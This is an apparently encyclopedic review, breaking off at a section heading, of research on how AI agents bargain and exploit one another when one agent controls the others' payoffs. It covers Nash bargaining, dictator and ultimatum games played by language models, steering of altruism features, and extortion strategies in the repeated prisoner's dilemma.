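# Bargaining and exploitation among AI agents when one agent controls what the others get

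## What it means to control another agent's outcome

AI agents now buy, sell, negotiate and share resources with one another, in experiments and increasingly in commercial use. An agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Most recent work uses language model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions and writes the messages. The parties are often unequal because one of them sets the price, owns the only supply, or moves after everyone else has committed. Economists have studied people in such positions for decades, mostly with small games played for money, and researchers now put AI agents into the same games.

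Asymmetric control means that one agent can change a second agent's payoff much more than the second can change its own or retaliate. The agent with more control is the dominant agent, and an agent whose payoff depends heavily on the dominant agent's actions is a subordinate agent. These labels describe positions in a particular game, not ability, so a weak model can be dominant over a strong one if it is the strong model's only supplier.

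### How a language model enters a game

A language model plays a game through a prompt, the text that describes its situation and the actions it can take. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over groceries. Each agent's prompt contains its role, the item, its reservation price (the worst price it can accept), whatever it knows about the other side's reservation price, a short persona such as a budget-conscious shopper, and the rules. The model answers with some reasoning, a message to the other agent, and an action (offer, accept or reject). An ordinary program then compares the two offers. If the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, the deal closes at the midpoint. Otherwise another round begins, up to a maximum of six.

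In the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), the king is powerful because the program lets that one agent move last and take everything. One fixed prompt gives the role, the rules, the payoff formula and the order of turns, and a new prompt each round gives the state of a shared stock and a summary of earlier rounds. Borah left names, ages and occupations out of the prompts so that stereotypes learned from training text would not be mistaken for effects of power.

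However, the model's payoff is only a number in a text, so a generous offer may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as any stable tendency. Reinforcement learning ties the payoff to behaviour more firmly, because it makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained some of their bargainers this way.

### Six sources of control

Most of the experiments draw on one or more of six sources of control.

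- Deciding the split: one player divides $100 and the other receives whatever the divider leaves.
- Making a take-it-or-leave-it offer: one player proposes $80 for itself and $20 for the other, who can accept or leave both with nothing.
- Moving last on a shared stock: three peasants draw from a pool, and a king then sees what remains and may take all of it.
- Replacing or excluding partners: a player who needs only one of two partners drops the one who asks for more.
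- Controlling supply: the owner of the only water for miles charges a lost hiker $1,000 a bottle.
- Holding information others lack: a seller who could accept $1.29 for a bag of rice asks $1.95 and calls it a fair price.

The subordinate agent's ability to respond depends on the kind of control it faces. The recipient of a dictated split has no way to respond, while the recipient of a take-it-or-leave-it offer can retaliate by destroying the whole sum, including its own share. Exclusion works only if the threat is believable. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let three people negotiate freely and found that greater bargaining power raised a player's payoff only where leaving one partner out was a credible threat.

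An agent can gain control of a supply without owning it first. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that competed for a limited amount of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap tier, leaving the rest with slow or unaffordable service. Sources of control can also combine, as when Borah's king announces the size of the pool to peasants who cannot check it.

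An agent may fail to use a source of control, and information is the least dependable of the six sources. In game theory, the better-informed party gets most of the gains, but in the haggling runs of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed party did better with all five models.

### Surplus, outside options and the Nash split

Suppose a buyer can get a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and a seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $1.00 difference is the surplus, the parties' combined gain from reaching an agreement. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement.

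A price of $1.50 divides that surplus evenly. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard argument for such a division. It assumes two highly rational bargainers who are equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. It requires that no other available agreement be better for both, and that a symmetric situation give them equal gains. The result also must not change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if either party's satisfaction is measured in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options.

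With transferable money, where a dollar is worth the same to either side, the rule becomes very simple. If the parties divide a sum M and have outside options d₁ and d₂, party 1 receives

x₁ = d₁ + ½(M − d₁ − d₂),

which is its outside option plus half the surplus. The same holds for party 2 with the subscripts exchanged.

Suppose two parties are dividing $100. If both have outside options of $0, the surplus is the whole $100 and each gets $50. If their outside options are $60 and $0, the surplus is only $40, and each party gets its outside option plus half of that surplus. The first gets $60 + $20 = $80 and the second gets $0 + $20 = $20. The product of their gains is 20 × 20 = 400, whereas dividing the money 70 to 30 or 90 to 10 would give 300. The stronger party would no longer accept an even division, because it would get $10 less than its outside option.

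The 80–20 result is very unequal, but it is not yet exploitation. Each party gains $20 from the deal, and the $60 gap between them existed before they began to talk.

Whether a $60 alternative earns its owner $80 depends on what kind of alternative it is. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected that economists often used outside options naively in Nash's formula. Their analysis of the moves open to each bargainer implies that an outside option affects the deal only if its owner would leave to take it. A $30 option would then change nothing, because its owner would not give up $50 to take it. A $60 option does matter, but if the bargainers are equally patient, the other side need only match it, which gives a split of roughly 60–40. This prediction did well against the conventional one in their experiment. The 80–20 split therefore suits cases where the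 $60 arrives automatically when talks fail, but is less suited to cases where a party must break off talks to get it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the commons

Nash also assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This holds when two agents haggle over rice, but not when one can take something from the other. Two simple games illustrate the problem this creates.

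In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can make a binding promise. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. In a single round, the players have equal power to hurt each other. Repetition lets a player reward or punish the other's earlier choices, and an extortion strategy uses this to make cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping a fixed, larger share of the surplus for its user.

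The commons problem extends the conflict to a common-pool resource, a stock that several agents draw on and can exhaust, such as a fishery. In Borah's version, four agents share a pool of $120, and each may extract up to $30 a round. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it extracts, plus a quarter of whatever is left in the pool. Extracting another $3 earns an agent $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by 75 cents, so the agent gains 25 cents while the group loses $2. Each agent earns $30 in a round if nobody extracts anything, but only $10 if everyone extracts the maximum and empties the pool. The remaining money doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, so the four can extract a total of $60 every round indefinitely. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently.

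The same formula shows the value of moving last. If three peasants extract $15 each, $75 remains. If the king then takes nothing, the king earns $18.75 and each peasant earns $23.75. If the king takes all $75, the king earns $25 and each peasant earns $5. Taking everything gains the king $6.25 in that round but costs each peasant $18.75, three times as much. The peasants have already moved, so they can't respond in that round, and no pool remains for later rounds.

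### Benchmarks for exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, but philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. The exploited party may still gain. A hiker who pays $1,000 for water is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one, so whether the deal is exploitative depends on the comparison with a fair deal. Some accounts also consider the exploiter's state of mind. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson requires that exploiters believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other party, which would be very hard to establish for a language model. A thinner definition, easier to use in experiments, is that exploitation means using control to take more than a stated benchmark allows, at the weaker party's expense. The difficulty is then choosing the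 benchmark, and four are in common use.

An equal split is the easiest benchmark to apply, but it ignores outside options and can give badly wrong answers when the surplus includes what a thing is worth to its buyer. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the sale of the $1,000 bottle creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the hiker keeps 99.9% of it. By this benchmark, the hiker is exploiting the water seller, and a fair price would be about $500,000.

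The Nash split accounts for outside options but takes them as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who needs cash after a burglary and would sell a phone for as little as $100, although it might fetch $1,000 with more time. The only buyer around would pay up to $200. The Nash price is $150, which does not account for the burglary. This is a serious weakness when the dominant agent can itself worsen the other's alternatives, for instance by buying up the remaining supply. The worse it makes them, the larger the share the Nash split gives it.

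A researcher can instead run the same game with equal powers and compare the results. This isolates the effect of control on a given set of agents, which is why Borah compares the king's game with one among four equal citizens. The result under equal powers is the baseline, and it need not be an even split. In the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, buyers run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 56% of the surplus when both sides knew both reservation prices. A buyer who took 56% with some added advantage would get more than an equal split but no more than that baseline. A collapsed pool can leave everyone worse off than under equal powers. This harms the subordinate agents, but by this benchmark it is exploitation only if the dominant agent took more than it would have taken as an equal.

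The remaining benchmark is how people behave in the same position. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided £10. If they failed to agree, each received a fallback payment that depended on how many words they had encoded in an earlier task. In about a quarter of pairs, one fallback exceeded £5. When neither did, people who could trade proposals freely for two minutes responded to the fallbacks about two-thirds as strongly as the Nash split implies, and 42% of their agreements were equal splits. When one fallback exceeded £5, equal splits fell to 8% of agreements and the response rose to 87% of the Nash prediction, not statistically distinguishable from the full prediction.

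So people tend to use only part of a moderate advantage but nearly all of an overwhelming one. The table applies the four benchmarks to a division of $100, assuming that players with equal powers would have outside options of $0 and settle at 50–50.

| Outside options | Agreement | Above equal split? | Above Nash split? | Above equal-powers result? | Above usual human result in free bargaining? |
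|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 70–30 | yes, by 20 | no | yes, by 20 | yes, somewhat |
| 60 and 0 | 80–20 | yes, by 30 | no | yes, by 30 | roughly equal |
| 60 and 0 | 90–10 | yes, by 40 | yes, by 10 | yes, by 40 | yes |

Human behaviour is not necessarily fair, and an agent that ends up with the same shares as people may not bargain as they do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people and language models in an identical trading game and finds that similar total gains can result from quite different conduct. The people made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. An agent that accepts nearly everything may look fair enough opposite a moderate partner but do very badly opposite one that controls the terms.

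## Dividing a fixed sum: dictator and ultimatum games

Two simple games separately measure how much an agent takes when it has control and how little it accepts when another agent has control.

### How the two games work

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say $100, and chooses how much to give to an anonymous recipient. The dictator keeps the rest and the game ends, so the dictator has complete control over the split. A dictator who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing.

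The ultimatum game adds one move, in which a responder accepts or rejects the proposer's offer of $x out of the $100. If the responder accepts, the responder gets $x and the proposer keeps the rest, but if the responder rejects, both get nothing. The selfish prediction comes from reasoning backwards from the responder's choice. A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing, so a proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $99. The veto therefore protects the responder only if the proposer believes the responder would give up money to use it.

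With outside options of zero, the Nash split is an equal split, so the useful benchmarks here are an equal split and how people divide the sum.

People depart from the selfish predictions in both games. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than 41,000 dictator decisions found that the average dictator gave away 28% of the money, but 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave it all away. In the ultimatum game, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues, proposers offer 40% on average and responders reject about 16% of offers. Rejections are concentrated among low offers, conventionally defined as those below about a third of the sum. The gap between 28% and 40% suggests that proposers' apparent generosity is partly caution about being refused.

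How much people give also depends on the set-up. They give about half as much when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. A 2014 re-analysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann, recorded in *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, found that Engel's results held up with one important exception. Dictators gave less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient.

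### Generous dictators and undemanding responders

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in both games. They assigned the models no personality, collected 100 valid answers from each model in each role, and compared the answers with an existing set of human decisions. As responder, each model stated the smallest amount it would accept.

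GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than the people did as dictators, but only Qwen offered significantly more as a proposer in the ultimatum game. Every model except DeepSeek would accept a lower minimum offer than people would as a responder. GPT-4o was the extreme case, giving away exactly $50 in all 100 dictator games and setting its minimum at $1 in all 100 ultimatum games.

A standard model of fairness shows how odd that combination is. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that a player who receives x while the other receives y acts as if to maximise

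U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0),

where α measures how much the player minds being behind and β how much the player minds being ahead. Consider a dictator who already has at least half of the $100. Keeping another dollar adds $1 but widens the lead by $2, at a cost of 2β. The dictator therefore keeps everything if β is below ½ and stops at an equal split if β is above ½. A responder who accepts a low offer s ends up with a utility of s − α(100 − 2s), against zero for rejecting it. With α = 1, the responder turns down anything under $33.33, which is close to the usual human cut-off. Accepting $1 requires an α of no more than 1/98, or about 0.01.

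GPT-4o's choices thus fit a β of at least ½ and an α of almost zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people, by contrast, mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β).

When two such agents meet, the division may well look fair, but the responder's power to reject an offer has no effect on the result. A human proposer who offers $10 takes a serious risk of losing the other $90, but a proposer facing GPT-4o could offer $1 and still keep $99, which is $49 more than an equal split. Fairness then depends entirely on the proposer choosing not to take more, and an experiment that pairs a model with a copy of itself would not reveal the problem.

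Not every model shows that restraint. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models make ultimatum offers out of sums from $10 to $10,000, with 50 repetitions of each combination of model, sum and type of player. The average offers covered most of the possible range:

| Model as proposer | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% |
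| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% |

If GPT-5 mini made its average offer to GPT-4o, the offer would exceed the $1 minimum and GPT-5 mini would keep about $92 of the $100. This is a prediction based on two studies that used different prompts, not an observed result. The models at the bottom of the table give away more than half of a sum they control, which Araujo and Uhlig suspect is a side effect of training models to be agreeable. A firm that used one of these models to negotiate could lose money as a result.

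The spread also makes broad summaries hard to use. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes language models as fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium than people in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games. In the ultimatum game, an offer close to equilibrium is almost nothing. The description therefore fits both GPT-5 mini and a model that always splits equally, although the two would treat a subordinate agent very differently.

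### How much the wording matters

Details that seem minor can change a model's generosity a great deal. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested this with eight models in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) or the system prompt (the standing instruction a developer gives a model before any user's message), one at a time. The eight system prompts were an empty one, three very short ones, and four long ones from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products.

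An equal split was the most common outcome in every variation. When models departed from it, they mostly gave more, except for Qwen. Short system prompts changed little. However, DeepSeek's long prompt made several models much more generous, including models from other companies. Grok's prompt had a similar effect on three of them, but Claude's prompt did not. How much an agent gives as dictator can therefore depend on text that its developer wrote for an unrelated purpose.

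Some models were much steadier than others. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed near 50–50 under almost all conditions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and, to a lesser extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini gave away a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", which no theory of fairness explains. Each model classified its own free-text answers, so classification errors could add to the apparent inconsistency.

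Who the parties are can affect offers more than the sum at stake. Araujo and Uhlig asked models either to play for themselves or to advise a human player, against either a human or another AI. They estimated that, with $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI but about 20% when it advised a person. DeepSeek's model offered human responders 27 percentage points more than AI responders, while Gemma offered humans 24 points less. A test in which a model plays for itself could be a poor guide to how it would act for a client.

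Personas can also change responders' decisions. Wang and colleagues gave their four models personas, such as an age, a gender or an occupation, and checked whether each one shifted the average decision. In the responder's role, 52% of these comparisons showed a significant change, more than in any other role they tested. Replacing a free numerical answer with a list of 21 options changed 55% of the models' decisions across their games. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness led reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to give more as dictators, the same direction as the effect in humans.

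Telling agents to be greedy has less effect than one might expect. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to hold greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and ran 2,700 ultimatum games over $10 with six models. The games covered all nine pairings of beliefs and several ways of prompting the agents to reason about themselves and each other. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 opening proposals, but they settled for 60–64% of the money on average, less than the 70% that the researchers had set as the mark of a greedy proposer.

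By the human benchmark this is hardly greedy, since human proposers typically try to keep about 60% without any such instruction. The games were not quite comparable, though, because Yadav and colleagues allowed up to five rounds. A responder could refuse an early offer without forfeiting the sum, which gave proposers a reason to concede. Concessions do not fully explain the result, because the greedy agents' opening proposals were already further from their target than the fair agents' were from theirs. The researchers suspect that training for cooperative behaviour restrains the models, but they did not test versions without that training.

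Fair proposers and fair responders reached agreement in every game. Greedy proposers and selfless responders did so in 95% of games, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence that the split was even.

### Locating altruism inside a model

All of these results come from observing models' outputs. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity that produces giving and then altered it. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with open weights, so anyone can inspect and modify its internal numbers.

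Such a model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. Its state at each layer is a long list of numbers in which many signals are mixed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features are easier to interpret than the raw numbers because many correspond to a recognisable idea.

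The researchers began with two dictator prompts that were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. The model gave 49.1% on average under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish prompt, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous prompt to get a difference δ. For each feature direction d, the dot product δ · d measures how much of that difference lies along the feature.

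They repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts with other sums, synonyms and phrasings, and kept only features that ranked high every time and always pointed the same way. From these they took the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all features. These were concentrated in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20. Some made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely in the output, and others did the same for "zero" or "minimal".

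To test whether the features cause generosity or only accompany it, the researchers gave the model the generous prompt but overwrote selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. Overwriting 328 features that were also relatively active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning had the largest effect, cutting giving by 10.3 percentage points. Overwriting 327 features associated with quicker judgements, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, cut it by 1.0 point, and overwriting a random selection of the remaining candidates cut it by 0.6. The 10.3-point drop is a little over a third of the gap in giving between the generous and selfish prompts, so the 328 features are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

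The two main groups of features also yield a steering vector f, a single direction that leads from the selfish pattern towards the generous one. The researchers added it to the model's internal state h under a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf.

Here α is the strength of the push, unrelated to the α in the fairness formula. Positive values moved the model's gifts towards an equal split, and negative values moved them towards zero. The same vector also worked in games that were not used to find it. In the trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way to a partner, who may return some of it. As the investor, the model sent 16.4% of its money without a push, 43.2% with a positive push and 2.8% with a negative one. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the vector does not just raise or lower every number the model writes.

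In the ultimatum game, a positive push raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept, and a negative push lowered both. The vector therefore seems closer to a concern for even division than to plain generosity. The same adjustment could in principle make a model fairer as a proposer and harder to exploit as a responder, if exploitation means getting less than an equal share. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers studied only one small model. They also derived the vector from prompts that named a character for the model to play, so it may partly capture how the model plays a generous character.

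### Are the models reciting a famous result?

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that both games are textbook examples. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of them, usually with the finding that people tend to share. A model might give $50 because that is the familiar answer, and its behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar situation where it had the same power.

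Some evidence supports this. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran dictator games with open-weight models and found mostly near-equal splits, which implied a stronger aversion to inequality than human experiments usually show. The models' written reasoning sometimes referred to the economics literature. When the researchers disguised the social side of the task, for example by presenting it as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. This would be consistent with recitation, but also with real concern for others, since a currency exchange gives no obvious reason to share. Araujo and Uhlig read their models' explanations for ultimatum offers and concluded that copying from the literature played little or no part. Such explanations are weak evidence either way, because a model can reproduce a familiar answer without mentioning its source.

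Changing the rules is a better test. Zhang and colleagues altered the dictator game so that each dollar given reached the recipient as either $4 or 25 cents. Giving the familiar $50 out of $100 then no longer produces equal payoffs. With a multiplier of 4, a gift of $20 leaves both players with $80. With a multiplier of 0.25, it takes a gift of $80 to equalize payoffs, at $20 each. A dictator who wanted the largest combined payoff would give everything in the first version and nothing in the second.

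The steering vector raised and lowered giving in both versions, and the researchers obtained similar results with multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. This counts against the idea that the features are tied to the textbook game, but it does not show that the model works out what would be fair under the new rules. With a multiplier of 4, any gift above $20 leaves the recipient ahead, so steering the model to give more can make the outcome less equal.

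Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested responders more directly. He changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. The sensible rule is then to reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A model that had memorised human behaviour would start accepting at about a third of the sum. The two rules differ only for offers in the thirties, which models playing against copies of themselves seldom made. Bin Tareaf therefore showed each of twelve small open-weight models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, in both the ordinary and the altered versions of the game.

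| What happened to the cut-off when rejection paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| It was in the right place | 1 |
| It rose, but to the wrong place | 2 |
| It fell | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It first appeared near the usual human level | 1 |
| There was no clear cut-off | 3 |

Only Qwen3-32B behaved as the recitation theory predicts. It had no cut-off in the ordinary game, but under the altered rules it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have paid more. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognised the game, and their answers did not predict how they played. Recitation in this narrow sense therefore explains little of the responders' behaviour.

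More often, models failed to adjust properly to the payoffs at all. The only model that applied the correct rule was also the only one trained to reason at length. This suggests that stronger models may do better, but one small model is weak evidence. All twelve models can run on one consumer graphics card and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

This failure could hurt a weak responder more than recitation would. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, including 10 points when it could have refused and taken an outside option worth 40.

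## Extortion in repeated games and the power to replace a partner

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that simple rules can force an unequal division in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists had generally assumed that no such rule existed. Neither player seems dominant in this game, because both have the same moves and payoffs and either can withhold cooperation in any round, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game gets only one chance to refuse.

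William Press found the first of them by accident. His computer search for another kind of strategy kept crashing because the program wrongly assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. Press showed the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later, as Press recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper.

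### How one player fixes the relation between two scores

The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player, X, bases each move only on the last round with the other player, Y. The possible outcomes of that round are CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and X's move is listed first. X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating next, one for each outcome.

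Press and Dyson's proof uses matrix determinants, hence the name zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a more elementary proof. X can't stop cooperating more often than it starts again, give or take one switch, so over a long game the changes in X's probability of cooperating must average out to zero. After CC, X has just cooperated, so the change is p(CC) − 1. After DC, X has just defected, so the change is p(DC). If v is the share of rounds that end in each outcome, then

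v(CC)[p(CC) − 1] + v(CD)[p(CD) − 1] + v(DC)p(DC) + v(DD)p(DD) = 0.

Y's behaviour affects how often each outcome occurs, but the equation holds regardless, and X alone chooses the four changes in it. X can therefore tie each change to the payoffs of the round just played:

change = φ[(X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P)].

Here P is the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1, and χ is the extortion factor. φ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. Since the changes average zero, the expression in square brackets must average zero too, which gives

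(X's average − P) = χ × (Y's average − P).

With χ = 3, X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times Y's, whatever Y does. Press and Dyson's example sets φ at 1/26, the midpoint of its permitted range.

| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
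| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X usually continues mutual cooperation and forgives half of Y's defections, which makes the rule look fairly harmless. But after defecting against a cooperating Y, X returns to cooperation only about a quarter of the time, and X never cooperates right after mutual defection.

Suppose Y always cooperates, so only CC and DC occur. X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. X's average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Y's is (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. If both players defect when they have no agreement, then 3 each is both the equal split and the Nash split, and X exploits Y by either benchmark.

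### Why cooperating is still the best reply

Y can't change the relation between the scores, but it can affect how high both of them are. With the probabilities in the table, the equation for X's changes becomes 4v(CC) + 13v(CD) = 7v(DC). Any long game that satisfies it is a mixture of three patterns:

- Both players always defect, and each averages 1.
- CD and DC occur in a ratio of 7 to 13, which gives Y an average of 1.75 and X an average of 3.25.
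- CC and DC occur in a ratio of 7 to 4, which gives Y an average of 1.91 and X an average of 3.73.

Y's score is a weighted average of 1, 1.75 and 1.91, so it can't exceed 1.91, which Y gets by always cooperating. If Y defects while X cooperates, Y gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but the probability that X cooperates in the next round falls from 85% to 50%. After a round of mutual defection, X won't cooperate again until Y has cooperated alone, for a payoff of 0.

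The amount X can usefully demand is limited. At χ = 1, both players average 3 if Y cooperates. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is one strategy with this factor. At χ = 5, X's best score is 3.94 and Y's is 1.59. As χ grows without limit, X's best score approaches 4.33, but Y's approaches 1, which Y could get by always defecting.

A subordinate agent in Y's position would gain nothing from remembering more than the last round. X reacts only to the last round, and Press and Dyson prove that against such a player, any strategy that uses a longer history produces the same scores as some strategy that uses only the last round.

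Y's best hope is that X will change the rule. If Y only adjusts its play to raise its own score, X can leave the rule in place and pay no further attention, as Press and Dyson note. But if Y thinks X might reconsider, Y can refuse to cooperate and wait for a better offer, which makes the game an ultimatum game spread over many rounds. Refusing gives Y strong leverage because X loses three points for every point Y gives up. X's advantage therefore depends on X being committed to the rule, since the game itself gives both players the same power.

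### People against programmed extortioners

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would give in to extortion. Sixty students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. They didn't know how long the game would last and weren't told whether their opponent was a person or a program. Two of the programs were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5.

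The other two programs were generous. A generous strategy also ties the two players' scores together, but it measures them relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation. When cooperation falls short, the generous player bears more of the loss, so it never earns more than its partner. Against any of the four programs, a student would earn the most by always cooperating. If students did so, the extortionate programs would earn more than the generous ones.

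The students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced but less than the generous programs. They earned 19.2 cents a round at χ = 3 and 20.8 cents at χ = 1.5, while the generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents. If the students had cooperated fully, the χ = 3 program would have earned about 37 cents a round.

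Against the χ = 3 program, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. They argue that confusion can't explain it, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions.

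Part of the result could be due to people copying the program's last move. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. The generous programs opened with cooperation and the extortionate ones with defection, so people who just copied the last move would have cooperated less with the extortionate programs even if they noticed no unfair pattern.

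Two years later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested the same χ = 3 program and its generous counterpart in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* and found the opposite ranking. They varied the length of the game and whether people knew they faced a computer, with 32 of the 256 students in each condition.

| What people knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
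| Not told that the opponent was a computer | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| Told that the opponent was a computer | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points that mutual cooperation would have given. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, as Press and Dyson would predict for players who learn to raise their own scores. An earlier report on these long games, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), adds that people cooperated 61% of the time even right after the extortioner defected. They averaged only 1.70 points a round.

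In the long games, people who were not told about the computer had just as much time to learn as those who were, yet generosity's lead was even larger than in the short games. Inexperience therefore can't be the whole reason that people resist. It isn't clear why knowing about the computer matters. People may resent unfairness less when it comes from a machine, or they may realise that a program can't be shamed into changing its rule. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human opponent known to follow a fixed strategy would have the same effect.

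There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that people pursue only their own payoffs. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the 2014 data and found that purely selfish learning couldn't explain how people played when a higher payoff meant accepting a less fair result. They also simulated pairs of selfish learners, which adopt a small change in strategy only if it raises their own payoff. About 6% of the pairs settled on mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

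Most pairs did cooperate when one player stayed selfish but the other followed a different rule, mainly trying to raise the joint payoff when the scores were close and to narrow the gap when they were not. When the learning rules could evolve slowly, selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games. A concern for fairness that lowers a player's payoff against a fixed extortioner might therefore raise it over a lifetime of other encounters.

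### Language models against the same programs

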